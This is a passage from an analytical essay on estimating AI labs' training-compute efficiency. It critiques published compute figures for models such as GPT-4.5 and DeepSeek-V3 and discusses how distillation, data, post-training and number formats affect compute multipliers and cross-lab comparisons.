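The estimate for GPT-4.5 shows how large the errors can be. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at about 4e27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 1e21 FLOP a month at 40% utilization, according to a rule of thumb from the forum writer Vladimir_Nesov. Together, these figures give a total of 1.2e26 to 5.4e26 FLOP, so the estimate from Mertens and colleagues is 7 to 33 times higher.

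If GPT-4.5 was trained with 2.5e26 FLOP, near the middle of that range, and the rest of the regression is unchanged, it goes from about 4x less efficient than OpenAI's average to about 4x more efficient. Compute then accounts for about 80% of the improvement since Llama 2 70B, instead of more than 100%.

The study's figure for DeepSeek-V3 has a different problem. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with 671 billion parameters of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At the standard six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3e24 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues' figure of about 6e25 matches the same calculation done with total parameters, and is 18 times too high. That probably explains why DeepSeek, a lab known for cheap training, has the lowest factor in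 the table.

The error also affects the paper's main robustness check. When Mertens and colleagues dropped Thompson's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and they still found that compute was the dominant source of progress. But counting only active parameters, compute rose 4x between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3. At the study's slope, that would raise the score by 0.5 in log-odds, about a quarter of the 1.8 difference between the two models. (The paper's table gives the difference as 2.5, which doesn't match the scores it lists.) Refitting the regression with corrected figures would also change the slope. Until someone does that, the study doesn't adequately support the claim that compute dominates at the frontier.

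### Small models and the largest factors

Microsoft and Nvidia have by far the largest factors, and both are known for small models that depended on larger ones. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on GPT-4o's output, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model. The count of operations for both small models leaves out the larger model's training, so they look more efficient than they would if they had been developed without a larger model.

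The regression can't separate the effect of learning from a bigger teacher model from real skill. But Microsoft's advantage over OpenAI disappears among the larger models, where there is less room for a bigger teacher, which is consistent with a teacher effect. So the factor of 60 seems to mostly reflect a way of making small models, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a frontier model from the same company.

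Minitron 4B is also the most efficient model from a large developer in the paper. It scored 18.0% using about 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction from the 10^23.1 FLOP that Google's Flan-UL2 used to score 16.6%. With small developers included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold reduction about equally to shared progress and developers' own techniques.

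Efficiency also varies widely within a single developer. After accounting for period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the ratio was 186. Some of this spread must come from errors in the compute figures, and some comes from fine-tuning, since 770 of the leaderboard models descend from 211 base models and inherit their token counts. The spread is still a reason not to assume that a lab has one efficiency for everything it builds.

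### Leads that come and go

Mertens and colleagues use a fixed term for each developer, which assumes that a lab's advantage over its rivals never changes. They acknowledge that they had too few models per developer to let the terms vary with time. They also left out ten reasoning models, which probably produced the largest temporary lead of the period.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. OpenAI used these techniques to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding, with less training compute. The saving varies by benchmark,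 and the estimate is based on limited data. Still, while OpenAI was the only lab with a reasoning model, applying the same efficiency multiplier to every lab could have understated OpenAI's effective compute by up to a factor of about ten.

Sources disagree about how long OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. nostalgebraist infers from benchmark trends that Anthropic got the full benefit about a year later than OpenAI. Both could be right, because a lab can know how a technique works long before it has the training data and software to use it at scale.

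AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold reproduced most of the advance with about half the compute, scoring 80% on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90%.

Even a lab that learns a rival's technique on the day of release must train a new model to use it. If that takes three months, the lab's released models will trail the rival's in training efficiency by a factor of about 1.3 when training recipes improve 3x a year, and about 1.8 when they improve 10x a year.

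Labs also choose not to use some well-known techniques. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Both recipes are public, so any lab could combine them. But Meta deliberately built Llama 3 without mixture of experts, a technique for which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates a 2x efficiency gain, or perhaps 3x for DeepSeek's version. The optimizer Muon, part of Moonshot's published recipe for Kimi K2, gives about another 2x, according to a forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. A lab that used neither technique could be several times less efficient than its rivals, even if none of them had secret techniques.

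The same comment compares three older families of models, Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common sense called HellaSwag. Each developer trained a range of model sizes with one recipe, so the comparison can use whole curves of score against compute. It reports a gap of more than 10x in compute, with no distillation or synthetic data to explain it. None of these models is close to today's frontier, and one benchmark can exaggerate a gap, but the example shows that big differences in efficiency needn't come from distilling a larger model.

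### The argument from Llama 3.1 405B

A well-known argument that leading labs have no important secrets is based on Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024. Meta published its conservative training recipe in detail. *Llama 3.1*, a set of technical notes on the model family, describes a standard Transformer that differed from Llama 2 mainly in having more and better data (15.6 trillion tokens, up from 1.8 trillion) and a longer training run. The model still came close to the best that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released. According to the argument, if those companies had similar amounts of compute and private techniques that made training ten times more efficient, their models should have been far ahead.

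The argument depends on figures for the rivals' compute. Epoch AI lists 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8e25 for GPT-4o and 3.6e25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only Meta's figure comes from published details. Epoch estimated the other two from the models' benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. This method assumes that the closed models are about as efficient as the ones used to fit the curves, so the similarity of the three figures can't be evidence that they are. Epoch reports that when it tested the method on held-out models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

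Some evidence doesn't depend on benchmarks. Epoch estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, based on OpenAI's hardware and the length of the run. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch converts to between 1.1e25 and 1e26 FLOP. These figures make it unlikely that the leading labs were using far more compute than Meta, but Anthropic could have used a third as much as Meta or more than twice as much.

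At the slope Mertens and colleagues found, if one lab's model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, a rival with a 3x efficiency advantage would score about 77%, and many people would call those models comparable. A tenfold advantage would give about 84%, a gap that would be hard to miss. The closeness of rival models is therefore good evidence against a tenfold secret advantage in mid-2024, but weak evidence against a threefold one.

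Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 showed that the conservative recipe could be improved substantially. DeepSeek reported that the model outperformed other open models. It was trained with 3.3e24 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B used about 11.5 times as much. Chip time gives nearly the same ratio, since Josephson cites 2.8 million hours for DeepSeek and 30.8 million for Meta, on slightly different Nvidia chips. If training efficiency across the industry improves 3x a year, five months of progress would account for 1.6x of the difference, or 2.6x if it improves 10x a year. That leaves a difference of 4x to 7x between the two recipes. Mixture of experts probably explains 2x or 3x of it, and DeepSeek's use of its own reasoning model in post-training may explain some of the rest.

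This is better evidence than most, because both labs published enough for anyone to count the operations. It also weakens the Llama argument, because within half a year the best public recipe was several times more efficient than Meta's. A rival lab could have had a similar advantage in mid-2024 without disclosing it.

### Whether efficiency can make up for less compute

Epoch AI examined whether labs with little compute can compete with the richest ones by being far more efficient. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

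A technique that helps every lab equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged, so Epoch looked for advantages that mainly help the poorer lab. One possibility is inventing better techniques, though Epoch thinks invention probably favors richer labs. A poorer lab has a strong reason to invent, and it can take risks that would be too expensive in a larger run. But testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, some techniques help more at larger scale, and richer labs can hire more of the best researchers. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

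Copying works in both directions, since rich labs read DeepSeek's papers too. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy finished training recipes.

Training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps labs that are behind. Epoch tentatively guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

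Epoch concludes that labs probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage at the frontier, but admits that the evidence is limited. The best Chinese models have stayed roughly the same distance behind the best American ones, as we would expect if neither the compute gap nor relative efficiency had changed much. But Epoch has better data on training runs than on total compute budgets, and even the data on training runs are confusing. For example, Epoch suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, whereas Mertens and colleagues rank xAI as the most efficient of the four leading American labs.

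An industry-wide multiplier therefore seems safer for ranking labs with very different amounts of compute than for ranking labs with similar amounts. If lab B trains three times as efficiently as lab A, A still has more effective compute when it has ten times B's raw compute, but not when it has only twice as much.

### What labs publish about their own efficiency

Labs occasionally publish claims about their efficiency, but the baselines make most of them hard to use for comparing labs. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced that its new recipe could match the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This is a proper compute-equivalent gain, but Meta measured it against its own earlier recipe.

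Meta also made an unusual claim about rivals, writing that Muse Spark was "significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison". Meta named no models and gave no number. A base model is a model before post-training, and the leading American labs generally don't release theirs, so Meta was presumably comparing itself with makers of open models. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because, as *Life After Llama* notes, Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data.

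The tenfold gain is relative to Llama 4 Maverick, which came out a year earlier, so it doesn't show that Meta pulled ahead of other labs. If the industry improved 3x over that year, Meta either closed a gap of about 3x or overtook rivals it had previously matched. If the industry improved 10x, Meta kept pace. The Decoder reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranked Muse Spark fourth on its index, saw the model as closing the gap to the frontier in a single release. That is consistent with Meta catching up. A fixed efficiency factor for Meta, estimated on Llama models up to early 2025, would have been badly out of date by then.

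Inflection AI reported that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI had never published GPT-4's compute, so Inflection must have relied on an estimate or on private information. Epoch AI found that the claim fits poorly with its own estimate of GPT-4's compute, because 40% of that estimate is 8.4e24 FLOP, less than the 1e25 FLOP that Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model.

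DeepSeek took the most useful approach. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the model's size, token count and chip hours, and lists its benchmark scores beside those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but claims no efficiency multiplier over any rival. Readers can use these figures to compare DeepSeek's training efficiency with that of any model whose compute is also public. Closed rivals don't publish their compute, so the comparison most readers wanted in December 2024 was still impossible.

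### How large the error is

If an analyst multiplies every lab's compute by the same industry-wide efficiency factor, the estimate will be off by the difference in efficiency between the labs' training recipes. The next table gives this error for several comparisons near the frontier, adjusted for release dates by assuming that efficiency improves 3x to 10x a year.

| Comparison | Difference in efficiency |
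|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B | 4x–7x |
| DeepSeek-V3 over GPT-4.5 | about 2x–10x |
| GPT-5 over Grok 4 | 4x–5x |
| Most over least efficient of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | about 2x–7x |

The second row combines DeepSeek's published figures with the hardware estimate of 2.5e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which puts OpenAI's compute at about 76 times DeepSeek's. GPT-4.5's higher MMLU-Pro score corresponds to about 8x more compute at the study's main slope, or 31x at the slope for larger models. Dividing the 76x by either figure gives the difference in efficiency. The last row uses the two samples in the regression.

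Most of these pairs attracted attention because one model was unusually cheap or expensive to train, so the typical difference is probably smaller. For two leading labs at an ordinary time, an error of 2x or 3x seems more likely. For a few months after a breakthrough such as reasoning models, the error could approach 10x.

An error of 3x is too large for a close comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates efficiency gains of 4x to 5x a year with two of its reference families, and at that pace 3x equals eight to ten months of progress. Anthropic's recent lead over GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months, which is 1.6x to 1.7x at the same pace. An analyst using an industry-wide multiplier could not tell from compute figures which of those two labs was ahead.

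Below the frontier, the errors are much larger. The developer factors run from 2.3x to about 60x, though both ends of that range are doubtful, so using one multiplier for all developers can distort a comparison between two developers' small models by a factor of 26. Giving each developer its own multiplier would not solve the problem, because the spread within developers is 41x. If that spread is symmetric, one model in five differs from its own developer's average by more than 6x.

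## Whether data, distillation and post-training belong in the multiplier

Some of the apparent difference in efficiency between labs comes from differences in what they count. Two labs could build the same model in the same way and report different multipliers if one counts only the final training run and the other also counts the compute for a larger model that helped teach it. They could also disagree about which improvements belong to the training recipe.

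### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gain comes from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic math, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

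Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labeled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from big AI labs. Millidge admits that the argument rests more on experience than on detailed evidence. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho still calls it the best case he knows of for this view.

Millidge proposed testing this with an experiment much like the one Patel and Han later ran. They found that the gain from data was about three times as large as the gain from models. Multiplying the two gains gave the 1.9x a year quoted earlier, but comparing the 2025 recipe on 2025 data directly with the 2019 recipe on 2019 data gave only 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. The direct comparison is the better estimate, so 1.9x is too high.

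An older study, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), fixed the training recipe at each scale and varied only the data across 416 experiments. Changing the details of the filter that selects web pages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%. A model of that size trained for longer on the best dataset scored 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and used 6.6x less compute. The 6.6x isn't a controlled result, because Meta's recipe may have differed in other ways. The models are long out of date, but the results show that filtering alone can improve a model substantially.

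Gundlach and colleagues read the same study more cautiously. They noted that the claimed gain for its best dataset was 10x, but that most older web datasets were within 3x of each other. In their own history of progress up to 2023, they put the gain from data at 3x at most, called that estimate highly uncertain, and left data out of their total.

The choice of test probably explains some of the disagreement. Since losses are hard to compare across datasets, researchers use benchmarks, and the measured gain depends on how well the data suit the benchmark. In Patel and Han's experiment, a varied collection of scientific papers, code and legal opinions did worse than an older set of web pages linked from Reddit. They think this is because their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect coding benchmarks to give very different numbers. Nobody tests models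 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on them.

A data multiplier measured on small models may also be smaller for frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large models can absorb almost any text and need more of it than a strict filter leaves.

Data would be hard to leave out of a comparison between labs, since an outsider would need both labs' datasets to isolate its effect. But a count of operations doesn't include spending on data. If one lab spends $1 billion on expert-written examples and another spends it on chips, the first will look more efficient even if their models are equally good and cost the same.

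### A student and its teacher

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) originally learned from the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) assigned to every possible next word, which carry more information than the word itself. The term now also covers training on text the teacher generated.

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a student model with half as many layers as Google's BERT and 40% fewer parameters. By the Epoch AI figures cited earlier, the student has 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of the training compute, so it looks more than 30 times as efficient as its teacher.

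The 3% may come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with much heavier training. Sanh and colleagues don't say how much compute BERT took. They trained their model on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, which is 2.9% of what they cite for RoBERTa. If so, the saving relative to BERT was smaller.

Even if distillation takes only 3% of BERT's compute, anyone starting from nothing would have to train BERT first, and so would use 103% of BERT's compute to get 97% of its score. Sanh and colleagues also built the student from every second layer of the trained BERT. When they started it from random numbers instead, it scored 3.7 points lower.

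Suppose, at a scale closer to today's, a lab trains a student with 1e24 FLOP, using outputs from a teacher that took 2e25 FLOP to train. The baseline recipe would have needed 1e25 FLOP to match the student.

| Compute counted | Total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 1e24 FLOP | 10x |
| Student and a twentieth of the teacher | 2e24 FLOP | 5x |
| Student and the whole teacher | 2.1e25 FLOP | about 0.5x |

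The middle row applies if the lab uses the same teacher for 20 students and divides the teacher's compute among them. In the last row, the multiplier is below 1 because training the model with the baseline recipe and no teacher would have used less compute.

This is consistent with *Distillation Scaling Laws*, which worked out how best to divide compute between teacher and student. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. If the lab wants only one student and still has to train the teacher, ordinary training is generally better.

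Generating the teacher's outputs can take very little compute by comparison. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens of text, according to Epoch AI. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so generating that text took about 3e20 FLOP. That is 0.03% of the student's training compute in the example. Labs that use synthetic text for much of pretraining use far more compute to generate it.

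Counting only the student's compute also hides how much the gain depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH. The 32-billion-parameter student nearly matched R1 on MATH (94.3% against 97.3%) but trailed it by more than nine points on GPQA Diamond.

### Why distillation mostly helps followers

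A multiplier from distillation doesn't carry over to bigger runs the way a better optimizer's might. Suppose the teacher in the example used the baseline recipe, so its effective compute is 2e25 FLOP. If the lab trains a student with 2e25 FLOP and assumes the 10x still holds, it will expect an effective compute of 2e26 FLOP, ten times the teacher's. But imitating the teacher gives no reason to expect that, because the student has less left to copy as it gets closer to the teacher. Ho also notes in his review that distillation lets a lab reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't give it access to higher ones.

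A student gains even less from a weaker or equal teacher. It could have produced most of the teacher's good answers anyway, and it may learn the teacher's mistakes.

This changes if something other than the teacher can check the answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the models then trained on the ones that worked. The smallest model improved by more than it would have from 22 times the compute, though the extra training used only about 0.04% as much compute as its original training. In a related test, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% with checked ones. So a lab at the frontier can improve a model using that model's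 own outputs, provided it has a reliable way to check them. Excluding that gain along with ordinary imitation would be a mistake.

The teacher may also belong to a rival. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. If MiniMax did, leaving out the teacher's compute attributes some of Anthropic's work to MiniMax's recipe, while including it adds compute that Anthropic used to MiniMax's total. Neither figure measures how efficiently MiniMax trains models by itself.

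Even within one company, it can be unclear which teacher to count. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, but V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on V2.5.

### Post-training

Davidson and colleagues converted improvements made after pretraining into compute-equivalent gains. They searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a technique let a small model beat a larger one. If the larger model had taken 20 times as much compute, they counted the technique as a gain of at least 20x on that test. Most techniques gave gains above 5x, and some above 20x. Ho summarizes the gains as usually 5x to 30x per technique.

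| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20x on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | over 9x on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | over 26x on math problems | 0.05% | 200x |
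| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10x on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900x at following instructions, nothing on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

These are gains on particular tests, in papers from 2023 or earlier. The largest are the least trustworthy, because when extra pretraining barely helps on a test, even a modest improvement equals an enormous amount of compute. Fine-tuning Google's PaLM on well-formatted scientific papers was estimated to equal a 1,700x increase in training compute on MATH, but only 5x on easier word problems. Davidson and colleagues found some of their estimates implausibly high and had little confidence in any single one. They also suspected that combining techniques gives much less than the product of the separate gains.

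Reasoning models are a better case for including post-training, since they improved on a wide range of tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. From this curve, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9x as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other pairs of models ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement.

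Ho and Berg estimated from Anthropic's models that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two effects multiply to about 10x, so each was roughly 3x. Turning on extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A lab could therefore report 10x or 3x for the same training, depending on how long it let the model think during the test.

Commenters on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* discussed whether reasoning training counts as algorithmic progress. One reader thought it complicated comparisons between old and new models. The reply was that nobody would object to counting the Transformer, but reasoning may differ because compute used to run a model can replace compute used to train it. That is a good reason to give both models the same amount of compute for answering and count whatever gain remains.

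The same rule would help with techniques that involve no training. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang et al., 2026) found that letting models look things up in their own training data while answering was worth about 5x compute on MMLU. If one lab tests its model with such a lookup and another doesn't, the comparison is weak evidence of how they trained their models.

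### Missing figures for post-training compute

Estimating a yearly rate, rather than a one-time gain of 10x, would take a series of models with known post-training compute, and Ho's review found too little public data for that. Ho and Berg had trouble estimating even a one-time gain. They had too few models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to fit a curve, and no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model. That left OpenAI and Anthropic, and for Anthropic they had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

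The main yearly figure Ho knows of for post-training is 3x, from an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. Ho's own guess of 10x a year for all training includes post-training, but he had no trend to base that part on.

The gap matters more as labs shift compute from pretraining to post-training, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes OpenAI doing for GPT-5.

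### Number formats and idle chips

Two runs with the same number of operations can cost very different amounts. One reason is that many AI chips do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, because each number takes up half the space, but operations in both formats count the same toward the FLOP total. Another reason is that chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

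If a chip can do 1e15 operations a second in 16-bit and 2e15 in 8-bit, a run of 1e25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours in 16-bit at 40% of peak speed. It takes half as many chip-hours in 8-bit at 40%, and twice as many in 16-bit at 20%, a fourfold difference between the two.

The multiplier can even fall when a change saves chip time. If switching to 8-bit slightly reduces accuracy and the lab needs 10% more operations to make up for it, its multiplier falls to 0.91x, although the run takes 45% less chip time.

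Memory can matter even more than the number format. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the original Transformer would need so much memory for very long texts that its chips would do almost no useful arithmetic. Later versions of attention fixed that.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that training time and the number of operations have fallen together since 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Savings from better use of the hardware played a relatively minor role. That may not hold for a frontier lab, which has to keep many thousands of chips busy at once.

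Savings like these belong in a comparison of chip-hours or dollars, and not in a FLOP multiplier.

### Matching the count to the question

An analyst can find out which lab is ahead without settling how to count the teacher's compute. The student's effective compute in the example is 1e25 FLOP either way, because the baseline would have needed that much to match it. Counting the teacher raises training compute from 1e24 to 2.1e25 FLOP and lowers the multiplier from 10x to about 0.5x, which leaves their product unchanged. Better data and post-training should count in full in this comparison because they contribute to how good the model is.

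Mixing conventions can cause large errors. If a lab discloses 2.1e25 FLOP including the teacher, and an analyst applies a 10x multiplier that excludes the teacher, the result is 2.1e26, which is 21 times too high. A lab that publishes a multiplier should also publish the compute figure it applies to.

A group that can get the teacher's outputs needs 1e24 FLOP to repeat the result. Without them, its best option is the baseline recipe, which takes 1e25. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities spreading, the lower figure is the relevant one while the teacher is publicly available, and the higher one is relevant if its owner cuts off access. Both figures assume that the group has equally good data, which may be harder to get than the chips.

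A comparison of which lab spent the most needs no multiplier. It should include teachers and synthetic data as well as the final run, and count a shared teacher once, under the lab that trained it. If the student's lab used a rival's teacher, 1e24 FLOP would count toward that lab and 2e25 toward the rival. Dollars would be a better unit than FLOP here, because they also include what labs pay experts to write data and the cost of idle chips.

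## How two labs could be measured against one baseline

Two labs' effective compute figures would be in the same unit if both labs used the same baseline. The most direct way to do this is for each lab to train a published recipe alongside its own. If the labs cooperate less, an analyst can translate results from one dataset to another, or use public benchmark scores to work out how much compute an open model family would have needed to reach the same scores.

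### Training the same reference recipe

Both labs train the reference recipe at several scales and their own current recipes at the same scales, and then score all the models on the same text. The reference models give a curve of loss against training compute C:

loss = E + G × C^(−a)

A lab's effective compute is the C at which this curve reaches the loss of the lab's own model. If the two labs' models have losses L_A and L_B, then

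A's effective compute / B's effective compute = ((L_B − E) / (L_A − E))^(1/a)

The constant G cancels, so a reference recipe that wastes the same share of compute at every scale doesn't affect the comparison. The steepness a affects it a lot. If a = 0.1 and lab B's loss is just 5% further above the minimum E than lab A's, lab A has 1.6x the effective compute of lab B.

Published reference recipes exist for small models. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers of 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on nine datasets with one documented procedure, and released the code, logs and intermediate models. Their largest runs took about 1e22 FLOP.

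They also compared other developers' models with these references. SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model trained with about 1e23 FLOP, averaged 66% over eleven benchmarks. The reference recipe averaged 67% with 1e22 FLOP on its best dataset, so SmolLM2's effective compute against that reference is only about 1e22 FLOP. With the same compute on FineWeb-Edu, the recipe averaged 60%, so SmolLM2's effective compute against that reference is above 1e22 FLOP, past the end of the curve. The labs therefore have to agree on the reference dataset as well as the recipe.

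### Loss per byte on new text

A model's total loss on a passage, measured in bits, is the length of the shortest code its predictions allow for that passage. Suppose two models each need 800 bits for a passage of 1,000 bytes. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the models score 4.0 and 3.2 bits per token, but both score 0.8 bits per byte because they predict the text equally well.

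Per-byte loss isn't perfectly neutral between tokenizers either. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) calculates it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary cuts text into fewer tokens but makes each one harder to guess, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

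Most of that head start must disappear during training, because good open models now need only about 0.5 bits per byte in total. A lab also chooses its tokenizer, so it seems fair to count a good one as part of its recipe.

A bigger concern is that per-byte loss may be a poor measure of usefulness when two models are close. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models with the same network design and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between loss and score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30 on four benchmarks, where a perfect relationship would give −1. One reason is that loss also depends on how well the model predicts an answer's format and wording, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest.

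Those models were similar in quality, and their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs of one model would. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) compared 80 models over a much wider range of quality and found that lower per-byte loss was strongly associated with higher MMLU scores. Per-byte loss is therefore better at detecting a large gap between labs than at showing which lab is ahead when they are close.

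Tan and colleagues used newly published text, which models are less likely to have trained on. Their July 2026 test has 7,000 samples in 14 categories. The table gives the code length as a percentage of the text's original size, so lower is better.

| Model | English fiction | News | Computer science papers | Mathematics papers | All 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 9.17 | 7.46 | 6.59 | 5.98 | 6.00 |
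| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base (Alibaba) | 9.73 | 8.25 | 6.52 | 5.78 | 6.24 |

These differences are large when converted to compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that loss may fall with compute at an exponent as low as 0.05, so a 2% change in loss means a 40% change in estimated compute. At that exponent, Google's model is 3.3x ahead on fiction and Alibaba's is 2x ahead on mathematics papers. These factors are rough because the true exponent differs between kinds of text, but whoever chooses the mix of text could clearly determine which lab comes out ahead.

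New text doesn't solve this problem, because a lab that trains on more mathematics papers will probably predict new ones better too. EuroLLM-1.7B, a model built for many European languages, did worse on mostly English benchmarks than one of the open references, despite using 13 times as much compute. That comparison partly measures what EuroLLM's developers wanted it to do. (People also write a lot of new text with AI, and a lab's model may find text from its own family easier to predict.)

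Each lab can partly separate the effect of its data from that of the rest of its recipe by also training a model on the reference dataset with its own recipe. Patel and Han used a similar design with public recipes.

### Translating results between datasets

Training the reference recipe at every scale on every lab's private data would be expensive. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a shortcut. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, using the same recipe throughout, and paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens. The losses on datasets 0 and 1 followed

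L_1 − E_1 = K × (L_0 − E_0)^κ

Here E_0 and E_1 are the losses that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and K and κ are constants fitted for each pair of datasets. The exponent κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. If a larger run halves the avoidable loss on one dataset, the same increase in scale leaves between 46% and 54% of the avoidable loss on the other.

The relationship still held for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. As few as eight runs on a new dataset substantially improved predictions. A lab could train the reference recipe on its private data eight times and disclose only the losses. An analyst could then use the public curve to estimate the rest of the private one.

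This works for the reference recipe but not for translating one lab's own recipe into another's. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that the translation fails if the architecture or training algorithm changes, and rival labs differ in both.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's loss on one kind of text predicts its loss on another. It used over 6,000 checkpoints, saved copies of models, many from partway through training. Changing the training data shifted the relationship substantially, but changing the tokenizer or replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had little effect.

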